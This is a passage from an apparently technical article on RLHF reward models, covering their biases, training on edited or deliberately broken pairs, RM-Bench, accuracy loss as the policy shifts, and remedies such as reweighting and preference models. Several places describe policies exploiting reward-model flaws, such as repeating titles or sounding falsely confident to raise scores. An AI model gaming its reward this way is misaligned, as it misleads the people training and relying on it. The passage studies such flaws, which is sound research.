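|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
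| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Title of the post | Same title, repeated | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

Both reward models were sensitive to who did what to whom, which simple word-matching metrics tend to miss. The 6.7B model was more accurate than the 1.3B model on sampled summaries, but it scored a repeated title higher than a single one 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the 1.3B model. Accuracy on sampled pairs would not have revealed this flaw, because ordinary models rarely write a title twice, but a policy in training might well start doing so if it raised the reward.

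The last row uses posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories without asking for advice. The smaller model preferred the irrelevant question about two thirds of the time. Most of the other posts in the dataset are about relationships, and many of them ask for advice, so the model had probably learned that asking for advice is a good way to end a summary.

### Training on edits

Edits can also supply training pairs. For Llama 3, annotators chose between responses from two models and then improved some of the chosen responses, either by rewriting them or by telling the model what to fix. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that this produced three responses, with the edited one ranked above the chosen one and the rejected one last, and Meta trained its reward model on these rankings. The edited responses provide evidence about answers better than those the models were writing,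 and training is supposed to move the policy toward such answers.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compares edited pairs with ordinary ranked ones. Annotators read two long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chose the better one, and marked the passages they liked and disliked in each. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, producing 277 chains of revisions with 1,303 steps in total. The researchers trained the model on pairs from different parts of these chains and had people and a GPT-4-based judge compare the results. The paper reports these comparisons as Elo ratings, which are higher for models that win more often.

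| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, people | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring steps, random selection | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169-point difference between all the neighbouring steps and the ranked pairs corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons. Annotation took only 9% longer than simply choosing the better answer (455 seconds compared with 419), probably because annotators spent most of the time reading.

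The study gives much weaker evidence that small edits are better than large ones. With equal numbers of pairs, people rated the model trained on single steps 8 points above the one trained on full rewrites, but the GPT-4 judge rated it 15 points below. Training on all 1,303 steps gave a small but statistically insignificant gain over full rewrites. Training only on first edits did worse than training on steps from the whole chain, perhaps because first edits mostly fix whatever went wrong early in the answer.

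The comparison with ranked pairs isn't perfectly controlled. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the full rewrites before using the edited pairs, but skipped this step for the ranked pairs. Imitation alone didn't help (the model was rated 1377, against 1383 for the original), so the extra step probably explains little of the difference, though it might have prepared the model to learn more from the edits. The ratings are uncertain because they come from only 263 human comparisons.

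Very similar pairs also cause a problem specific to DPO. DPO scores a response by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, so the tokens before the first change cancel when the two responses are compared. The loss falls when the edited version becomes more likely relative to the original, even if both become less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO on neighbouring steps could make the model degenerate badly, and got better results with a variant designed for similar pairs. Llama 3's developers had related trouble with formatting tokens that appear in both responses, and left those tokens out of the loss. A separate reward model doesn't assign probabilities to text, so it can't fail in this way.

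### When the edited version isn't better

In most datasets of edited responses, nobody compares the two versions. The edited one is labeled better on the assumption that the edit improved it. In the summarization data, a second reader preferred the original 14% of the time overall and 24% of the time when the edit had shortened the summary. Some of those choices were surely mistakes by the reader, but some edits probably did make the summary worse.

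Chains of edits have a further weakness. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that a half-revised answer may be worse than the original, because its style or purpose is no longer consistent. The full rewrite could therefore be a clear improvement even if some of the edits leading to it weren't.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues ran into bad edits while building *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset from NVIDIA with 14,461 edited responses. Some annotators wrote feedback on each response, and others used it to revise the response. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The developers had these tasks redone, then paired the good edits with the bad ones. These pairs are useful because an editor worked on both versions, so a reward model can't identify the better one just by detecting signs of editing.

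The reward model might still use length as a cue. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Length is a much stronger cue in the code portion of the main dataset, where edits added 782 characters, or 35%, partly in comments and explanations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used the main dataset to teach a model to edit. If someone turned that dataset into comparison pairs instead, the reward model could learn that longer code is better, much as a reward model trained on cross-model data can learn to recognize which model wrote a response.

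The choice of responses to edit also matters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues excluded responses that most annotators rated perfectly helpful, since there was nothing to improve, and those rated not helpful, since they needed a complete rewrite. The resulting pairs show how to improve a mediocre answer but contain few examples of the best and worst responses a policy might write.

### Inserting errors on purpose

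Making a good response worse is often easier than making it better, and the label is more reliable if someone checks that the edit did make it worse. Programs are convenient for this because tests can do the checking. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) took correct solutions to short Python problems and changed each in one place, for example by swapping a comparison or shifting a number by one. It kept a changed program only if it failed a hidden test that the original passed, which left 7,358 bugs. Without that step, some programs labeled wrong would have been correct, since replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" does no harm if the two values are never equal.

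A damaged program can also contain clues that give away the answer. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge partly on pairs of correct and deliberately broken programs. The dataset's creators had removed comments describing the errors so that a judge would have to read the code. Meta also made pairs by damaging good answers for Llama 3's image tasks, using a language model to insert mistakes and treating the damaged versions as the rejected responses.

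RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. For each chat question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers then used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors. After people checked both versions, fewer than 40% of the 519 candidate questions remained. One edit changed only "quantum superposition" to "quantum entanglement" in a sentence about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

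Chat questions make up only about a tenth of the benchmark. Each maths or code pair has a right and a wrong response sampled from GPT-4o, and each safety pair has a refusal and an answer. But for every pair, GPT-4o rewrote both responses in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Matching each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine pairs for each original pair. The right response has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairs, the styles match in the Normal pairs, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in the Hard pairs.

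On chat questions, one reward model chose the right answer 83.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 3.8% of the time when the right answer was short and the wrong one was detailed. Style may not explain all of that drop, because the detailed wrong answers also contained much more information, averaging 406 tokens compared with 40 for the short answers. Someone might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one small error to a single correct sentence, but the benchmark counts that preference as a mistake.

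The top-ranked reward model in 2024 scored 70.1% overall and 46.6% on the Hard pairs, worse than guessing. To separate its judgement of content from its taste in style, suppose the right response has a reward advantage c for content and the more elaborate response gets a bonus s. Then, roughly,

Easy = σ(c + s), Normal = σ(c), Hard = σ(c − s)

The Easy and Hard scores determine c and s. The Normal score provides a check. It is within four points of the formula's prediction for each of the five reward models below.

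| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, top in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Best Skywork-Reward-V2 model | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.19 | 0.52 |

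SOLAR did far better than the top-ranked model on the Hard pairs, even though it was a worse judge of content, because it slightly preferred plainer answers. The two Gemma rows come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which gave more weight to training pairs estimated to reduce the reward model's reliance on style. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on the Easy pairs. The style bonus shrank by about two thirds, but the reward model was no better at judging content. The paper also used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights, so its result isn't an independent test.

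By contrast, most of the progress reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes from better judgement of content. Its best model, trained on tens of millions of pairs, averages 96.0% on RM-Bench. Some later systems scored lower, with *Skill-RM* (2026), a judge built on a large language model, at 91.5% and the 8-billion-parameter version of RIGHTDIFF at 76.1%.

Giving long answers lower scores helps a reward model on the Hard pairs, so even a high score there doesn't rule out a length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias by using a model to make correct solutions to school maths problems wordier, raising their average length from 171 words to 477. Both versions should beat a wrong solution equally often, but length had a significant effect in all five reward models tested. An older model gave the wordy solutions higher scores, while several newer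 ones gave them lower scores, sometimes lower than a wrong answer's. Three of the four newer models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

Fein and colleagues also found a bias against expressions of uncertainty. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, reward model accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

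### From an edit to a whole response

A reward model can choose the right response in a pair for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues trained their judge to list the differences between two responses before choosing one, then compared its list with a reference list prepared by a stronger model. When they rewarded only the final choice, the rate of correct choices without matching evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. Accuracy rose slightly on RewardBench, an older benchmark, but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench. When they also rewarded the listed differences, the rate fell to 5.1% and RM-Bench accuracy rose to 76.1%. For an edited pair, the reference list is a record of the edit.

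Edited pairs are less informative than sampled pairs about trade-offs. Suppose every edit in a training set either corrects an error or cuts padding, and the edited version always wins. Any reward model that gives positive weight to both accuracy and brevity ranks every pair correctly. But the ratio of those weights determines whether a padded correct answer scores higher than a short one with a mistake, and the training set contains no evidence about that ratio. Sampled pairs often involve such conflicts, and people's choices in those pairs show how much each quality matters.

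Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the quality of policies trained with the same reward models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Each figure seems to rest on twelve data points, from four reward models and three kinds of task, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers also used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, which may have affected the result.

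An edit test matters more for a policy when the policy's responses often differ in the way the editor chose. Suppose a reward model catches 95% of inserted factual errors, but only one in ten pairs from the policy has a factual error in just one response. If the reward model is also right on 95% of those pairs, and on 65% of the rest, its overall accuracy on the policy's pairs is 68%. Catching every factual error would raise that by half a point.

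## Why does a reward model become less accurate on the policy it trains?

As training changes the policy, the reward model has to rank responses that look less and less like the ones it learned from. In the summarization project, measured accuracy fell on the trained policy's summaries, and closer pairs and noisier labels may explain most of that fall. But there are also reasons to expect the reward model itself to get worse at ranking the policy's responses.

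### Why unlimited data may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this can happen even with unlimited training data. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers fit the reward model to pairs from the starting policy. With unlimited pairs, they would find the parameters θ_old that fit those pairs best.
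2. People's true preferences lie outside the model class, which means that no setting of the parameters reproduces them exactly. Even the best fit makes mistakes, and it tends to make them where they add little to the training loss, on responses the starting policy rarely writes.
3. Reinforcement learning changes how often the policy writes each response.
4. Some of those rare responses may now be common, so other parameters, θ_new, will usually fit the new pairs better.

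If L_new is the average loss on pairs from the current policy, then

L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new)

The two sides are guaranteed to be equal only before the policy changes. Because θ_old also determines the direction of every policy update, training may never reach the best policy. Statisticians call this problem covariate shift under model misspecification.

The inequality follows from the definition of θ_new, but the gap could be tiny. It is also about the loss, and a reward model with a higher loss can still order just as many pairs correctly.

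Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A third of people rank them A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

The starting policy writes B 90% of the time, and A and C 5% of the time each. Nearly all pairs of different responses compare A with B or B with C, so the best-fitting scores put A first, B second and C third. This order matches the majority preference on 97% of those pairs. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards A. Once the policy writes A 90% of the time, and B and C 5% each, almost half of the pairs compare A with C. The majority prefers C to A, but the reward model scores A higher, so its accuracy falls to 51%. Refitting it to the new policy's pairs gives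 the order C, A, B and brings accuracy back to 97%.

Ackermann and colleagues consider a milder kind of misspecification. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but that the true reward is too complex for the reward model's network to represent. A bigger network could fix this, but no network that gives each response a single score can represent a cycle of preferences.

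### What if the reward model could represent the truth?

For each pair, the average loss is lowest when the reward model predicts the true probability that people prefer each response. A reward model that gets every probability right therefore has the lowest possible loss on any policy's pairs. If the model class contains such a reward model and the data cover all responses, unlimited training will recover it, up to a constant added to all rewards for the same prompt. This reward model remains optimal when the policy changes.

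The data have to cover all responses because otherwise two reward models could fit the training pairs equally well and disagree about all other responses. Language models formally meet this condition, since they give every possible text a probability above zero. But if the starting policy writes a response with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, no real dataset will contain it.

With limited data, a reward model can become less accurate even when it could represent the true reward function. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a small case with three responses, where people are evenly split between the second and the third. The second and third should get equal rewards, but if nearly all the training pairs compare the first with the second, the reward model may be accurate about the first two and wrong about the third. This error does little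 harm until the policy starts producing the third response.

Reinforcement learning, like best-of-N, favours responses that the reward model overrates. The policy tends to produce more of these responses as it trains, so the reward model is likely to become less accurate on the policy's outputs.

### Reweighting the old pairs

If the reward model becomes less accurate because it fits the wrong mix of pairs, one solution is to change the mix. Ackermann and colleagues do this with importance weighting, a standard method, without collecting new responses or labels.

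The probability of drawing a particular labelled pair is the product of four things: the probability of the prompt, the policy's probability of writing each of the two responses, and the probability that people choose the one they chose. The prompts and the people stay the same when the policy changes, so those factors cancel when we divide the new probability by the old one. What remains is

weight = [π_new(y⁺ | x) / π_old(y⁺ | x)] × [π_new(y⁻ | x) / π_old(y⁻ | x)]

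where π_old is the starting policy and π_new is the current one. Multiplying each old pair's loss by its weight gives, on average, the loss on the new policy's pairs.

In the example with the cycle, the policy now writes A 18 times as often as before, B 1/18 as often, and C as often as before. Pairs of A and C get a weight of 18, pairs of A and B get 1, and pairs of B and C get 1/18. With these weights, the old pairs produce the order C, A, B, the same order that new pairs would produce.

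Ackermann and colleagues prove that this method finds the best fit for the new policy as the number of pairs grows, but its error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight. If that weight is 18, a guarantee as strong as the one for unweighted pairs can take 18², or 324, times as many pairs.

The weights are much more extreme for long texts, because a response's probability ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences multiply. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. The logarithm of the weight then has a variance of 0.9 for a pair of five-token responses and 9 for a pair of 50-token responses. If the logarithms are normally distributed, the share of the data that effectively remains is e to the power of minus the variance. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 pairs. Under these assumptions, weighting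 would leave the equivalent of about 113,000 pairs for five-token responses and about 34 for 50-token responses.

A common remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power η between 0 and 1. This reduces the variance of their logarithm by a factor of η², but the reward model no longer fits the new policy's pairs. It fits pairs from an in-between distribution, in which each response has a probability proportional to

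π_old^(1 − η) × π_new^η

This is the new policy when η = 1 and the old policy when η = 0. Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001 in their main language experiments. At that setting, a pair whose weight at η = 1 would be e¹⁰⁰ times another's gets only about 1.1 times as much. They describe this as roughly averaging the ratios over a response's tokens, but averaging over their 106-token chatbot replies would need an exponent of about 0.009.

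### Does reweighting work?

Ackermann and colleagues first tried their method on a toy task, in which the policy picks a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. They measured accuracy as how often the reward model and the true reward ranked pairs of the current policy's samples in the same order. Accuracy was high at first but fell quickly as the policy moved, while the true reward rose and then dropped. Retraining with unflattened weights restored accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

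In the language experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled the pairs and evaluated the final policies. The learned reward model was retrained after every 100,000 training samples. The table shows how often the gold reward model scored the policy's response higher than a reference response.

| Task and policy | Standard training | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
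| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, raising the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. Two rounds of retraining increased the total running time by only 104 minutes, from 549 to 653.

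These results show that the policies improved, but not that the reward model ranked their responses more accurately, since the researchers reported that kind of accuracy only for the toy task. They had also made another change. After each retraining, they measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting policy, on the grounds that the reward model was now accurate there. They tested the changes separately on summaries with Pythia 1B:

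| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Reset parts of the training algorithm | 60.0% |
| Move the reference point for the KL penalty, keep the old reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, retrained twice | 71.7% |

About two thirds of the total improvement came from moving the reference point, with no change to the reward model. This let the policy move further from where it started, and the win rate rose by 8 points. If the original reward model had been badly wrong about responses that far from the starting policy, the extra movement should have made the results worse. So the original reward model was still useful for training there, even if its accuracy had fallen. Weakening the penalty by lowering β also helped, but less than the full method.

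The remaining 4 points may not come from the weights. When the researchers varied η from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate after one retraining stayed between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. The win rate for standard training was 64.4%. If the weights were responsible, we might expect a stronger correction to do better, at least until the variance became a problem. A run with η = 0, which retrains the reward model on equally weighted pairs, would show how much the weights contribute.

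Retraining the reward model less often gave better results in the experiments, although in theory developers should retrain it after every policy update. The researchers suspect this is because each retraining also resets the part of the algorithm that predicts future rewards, which then takes a while to become accurate again.

The method also requires the starting policy's probability for every response in the dataset. This is easy to compute if all the responses came from one known model, but harder for a public dataset with responses from many models.

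### Collecting new labels

The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare the current policy's responses. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020, alternating between sending batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining their models on all the comparisons collected so far. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh feedback. Meta also collected labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on the new responses.

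New labels can help with both problems above. They give the reward model the right mix of pairs, as weights do, but they also add information about responses that the old dataset barely covered. Developers can probably keep some older pairs too, since mixing in a quarter of UltraFeedback pairs barely reduced accuracy on the policy's pairs in the experiment by Razin, Wang and colleagues.

The improvement from one batch to the next is harder to interpret because each new batch makes the dataset both larger and more recent.

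New labels may also contain less information than old ones. If the labellers' agreement rates for the two 6.7B summarization models are accurate, we need about twice as many labels on the trained policy's pairs as on the supervised model's to measure a difference between two reward models with the same precision. The trained policy's rate is very uncertain, but the problem is probably common, because training tends to make a policy's responses more alike.

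Some developers have tried to avoid the cost by generating the labels automatically. In one method, Reward Learning on Policy, the policy writes several responses to each prompt and a second model groups those with the same meaning. A response from the largest group becomes the winner and one from another group the loser, though the most common answer isn't necessarily the best, especially for a summary. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented this method, it did worse than leaving the reward model alone in three of four comparisons. For Qwen's summaries, the win rate was 72.8%, against 80.5% with standard training.

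### Whose responses should a judge learn from?

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (March 2026) tested the effect of the training data more directly in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. Their reward model is a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it. They trained three copies, based on Qwen3-32B, to tell correct maths answers from incorrect ones, using labels from a larger model. One copy learned from the responses of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a weaker model), another from those of Qwen3-8B (a stronger one), and the third from those of Qwen3-1.7B (the policy they were about to train).

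They then used each judge to train the policy on 3,000 maths problems and tested the policy on five maths competitions. The last column leaves out the 2024 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Source of the judge's training responses | Policy's average score | Average without the 2024 tournament |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Weaker model | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Stronger model | 40.4 | 44.6 |
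| The policy itself | 43.4 | 45.9 |

The policy scored 35.2 before training, and training it with any of the judges raised its score. Each of the three trained judges had become more accurate on new responses from the model whose responses it was trained on. But only the judge trained on the policy's own responses led to a better policy than the untrained judge did. The other two led to slightly worse policies, so what they had learned about other models' mistakes apparently didn't carry over to the policy's.

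However, the advantage of on-policy training is small and depends heavily on one competition. On the 2024 tournament, the policy scored 33.3 with the on-policy judge and 26.7 with the untrained one. On the other four competitions, it scored only 0.3 points higher with the on-policy judge than with the untrained one, but still 1.3 points higher than with the two off-policy judges.

The judges also scored single responses, so the study isn't directly about comparison pairs. "On-policy" here refers to the policy before training. The judge stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the study shows the value of starting with the right responses, but not of updating the judge along with the policy.

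On-policy data also doesn't help a judge that is too weak to learn from it. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own responses, its accuracy barely improved. Policies trained with this judge scored 37.8, compared with 38.8 for policies trained with an untrained judge of the same size.

### Letting the reward model see inside the policy

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) introduced R2M, a method that gives the reward model more information about the policy. As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. R2M condenses the policy's hidden states for a response into a single vector, blends it with the reward model's own representation of the text, and uses the blend to compute the score. At the start of training, the blend contains only the reward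 model's own representation, and the policy's share grows over time.

After each policy update, R2M also trains the parts of the reward model that read the hidden states and produce the score. For each prompt, it pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and treats the first as the winner, so the labels come from the reward model itself. Late in training, the responses become so similar that their scores are nearly equal, so the loss includes an extra term that widens the differences between scores.

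These are the win rates for R2M, a fixed reward model, and some partial versions of R2M after training with RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Final layer retrained on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without training the new parts | 24.4% | 50.6% |
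| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Retraining the reward model on its own labels helped on one task and hurt on the other, while R2M helped on both. The hidden states seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 25.4%.

It is less clear that R2M works by keeping up with the policy. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another, but they measured this on UltraFeedback's test pairs, not on the policy's own responses. The policy's hidden states could help just because they come from a second language model that has read the same text. Repeating the experiment with hidden states from the fixed starting policy would help separate the two explanations. R2M also gives the policy another possible way to influence its own score, since changes in its hidden states can raise the reward for the same text.

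### Judging two responses together

All these remedies update a model that scores one response at a time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing it with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. They argue that a preference model depends much less on where the training pairs come from.

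A reward model's score for a response summarizes how that response compares with the others in the training data, so the score can change when the others do. A preference model instead predicts a preference for each pair. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any preference, its best prediction is the share of people who prefer the first response, no matter how often the pair appears. In the example with the cycle, it could learn that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and all three would still be true after the policy moved from B to A.

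This also matters when developers keep collecting data. Munos and colleagues say that a reward model has to be relearned after each round, while a preference model can keep what it has learned and add to it. In the cycle, relearning the scores each round would move the policy to response A, then C, then B, then back to A, without ever settling. Munos and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Here, that policy writes each response a third of the time.

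The claim has limits, most of them stated in the paper. The ideal prediction for a pair is the same across sources only if each source can produce that pair. With a real network and limited data, the preference model will be more accurate on the kinds of pairs it has seen most. In the cycle, only about 3% of the starting policy's pairs of different responses compare A with C. A dataset of 100,000 such pairs would contain about 2,700 of these comparisons, which is plenty, but a dataset of 100 would contain about three. Language models can write so many responses that most pairs never appear in the data.

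The advantage also applies only to preferences that no set of scores can represent. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the network is flexible enough, a reward model also has the same ideal solution for every policy. Both kinds of model can become less accurate as the policy changes if the network is too small or the data too sparse.

In summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues found that one of their policies trained with a preference model beat a policy trained with a reward model in 60% of comparisons, according to the language model PaLM 2. They warn that this isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because the two learned models may differ in quality. The test also compares the final policies, so it doesn't show how either model's accuracy depends on its training pairs.

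Comparing responses in pairs also takes more computation. With eight responses to a prompt, a reward model computes eight scores, while a preference model has 28 pairs to compare, or 56 if it reads each pair in both orders. The extra computation may be worthwhile for other reasons. Aggarwal and colleagues had a small untrained judge score responses to general requests either one at a time or in pairs. The resulting policies had length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 40.1% with individual scoring and 43.9% with pairwise scoring.

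Munos and colleagues include a KL penalty in their training objective to keep the policy near a reference policy, partly because the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those it was trained on.

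## How does the choice of pairs change measured disagreement between reward models?

The amount of disagreement measured between reward models depends on which responses they compare. Nobody can label everything a policy writes, but developers can easily have several reward models score the same responses and check whether they agree. If two models rank a pair differently, one of them is wrong, so many training methods treat disagreement as a sign that the scores are unreliable.

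### Measuring disagreement

Let a model's margin on a pair be its score for one response minus its score for the other. Researchers mostly use these measures:

disagreement rate = share of pairs on which two models' margins have opposite signs

score variance = variance, across models, of the score for one response

margin variance = variance, across models, of the margin on one pair

They can give very different impressions of the same two models, as in these made-up examples:

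| Model A's scores | Model B's scores | Ranked differently? | Variance of first response's score | Variance of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 3 and 2 | No | 8 | 0 |
| 6 and 0 | 2 and 0 | No | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | Yes | 0.125 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the scores differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the training loss. In the middle row, both models score the first response higher, but one uses a wider scale. The bottom row has the lowest score variance, and it is the only one where the models disagree about which response is better.

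Arbitrary constants also interfere with ways of combining scores. Suppose a developer takes the lowest score from five reward models as a cautious estimate. If one model happens to score every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the lowest score always comes from that model and the other four have no influence. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty to the training loss:

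penalty = η × average of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

This penalty pulls the two scores in each training pair towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, uses the same penalty and warns that people often overlook it, which can make uncertainty look larger than it is. Because the penalty ties a score of zero to the midpoint of each training pair, reward models trained on the same pairs share roughly the same zero point, but a model trained on pairs of excellent answers and one trained on pairs of poor answers would not.

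Researchers have also defined formal distances between reward functions, designed to ignore differences that can't affect the best policy. One of them, EPIC, removes these differences and then measures how strongly the remaining rewards correlate over a chosen distribution of situations and actions. STARC, a later family of distances, also rescales the rewards before comparing them. A language model has too many possible responses to check them all, so estimating either distance requires choosing which responses to sample and how to weight them.

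### The same models on different pairs

Suppose the better response in a pair has a true advantage of g, and each of two reward models sees g plus its own random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each model ranks the pair correctly with probability Φ(g), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The models disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens with probability

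2 × Φ(g) × (1 − Φ(g))

| True gap, g | Each model is right | Models rank the pair differently | Margin variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% | 1 |
| 1 | 84% | 27% | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 4% | 1 |

The models are equally noisy in every row, but they would seem nearly interchangeable if tested on pairs with a gap of 2 and would seem to hardly agree if tested on pairs with a gap of 0.5. The margin variance doesn't change because it depends on the models' errors, not on the gap.

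In the summarization project, researchers compared the choices of their 1.3B and 6.7B reward models on the same three sets of summaries they used to measure agreement between labellers.

| Model that wrote both summaries | The two reward models agree |
|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 78.8% ± 1.8 |
| 6.7B, supervised | 78.8% ± 1.0 |
| 6.7B, trained with reinforcement learning | 71.4% ± 2.0 |

The disagreement rate rose from 21.2% to 28.6% on the trained policy's summaries, a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. In the simple model above, this could happen if the typical gap shrank by about a fifth, or if the gap stayed the same and the reward models' errors grew by about a quarter. We can't tell which from the rates alone. Labellers seemed to agree less on these summaries, which suggests smaller gaps were at least part of the cause. Margin variances would help separate the two explanations,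 because they would rise if the reward models had become noisier, but not if the summaries had only become more alike.

These two reward models also made many of the same mistakes. After the correction for label noise used earlier, their accuracies on the 6.7B supervised model's pairs are about 77% and 81%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 33% of those pairs, but they disagreed on only 21%. The estimates imply that both models were wrong on roughly one pair in ten, compared with fewer than one in twenty if their errors were independent. The overlap is probably partly because some pairs are harder than others and partly because the models learned the same biases from the same labels.

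### Models that differ only in their random seeds

*Helping or Herding?* tested reward models that had almost everything in common. The researchers pretrained five copies of the T5 language model, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters.

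On held-out pairs from the training data, the 25 largest models were almost equally accurate. Their accuracy averaged 71.4% for Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% for replies from a helpful assistant (standard deviation 0.6 points). The researchers then used each model to pick the best of several responses sampled from a policy that had received only supervised training. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same response.

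| Number of responses | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Assistant, same pretraining | Assistant, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 50.3% | 63.5% | 53.6% |
| 32 | 49.7% | 32.3% | 46.6% | 34.5% |

With two responses, agreement on the best one is the same as agreement on a within-model pair. Two reward models from the same pretraining run ranked about 14% of pairs differently, and reward models from different runs ranked 19% to 22% differently. Agreement falls with more responses, partly because the best few of 32 are usually close in quality.

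More accurate reward models didn't necessarily agree more. As the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries rose from 65.8% to 71.4%, but agreement between models from the same pretraining run fell from 90.4% to 85.9% of pairs.

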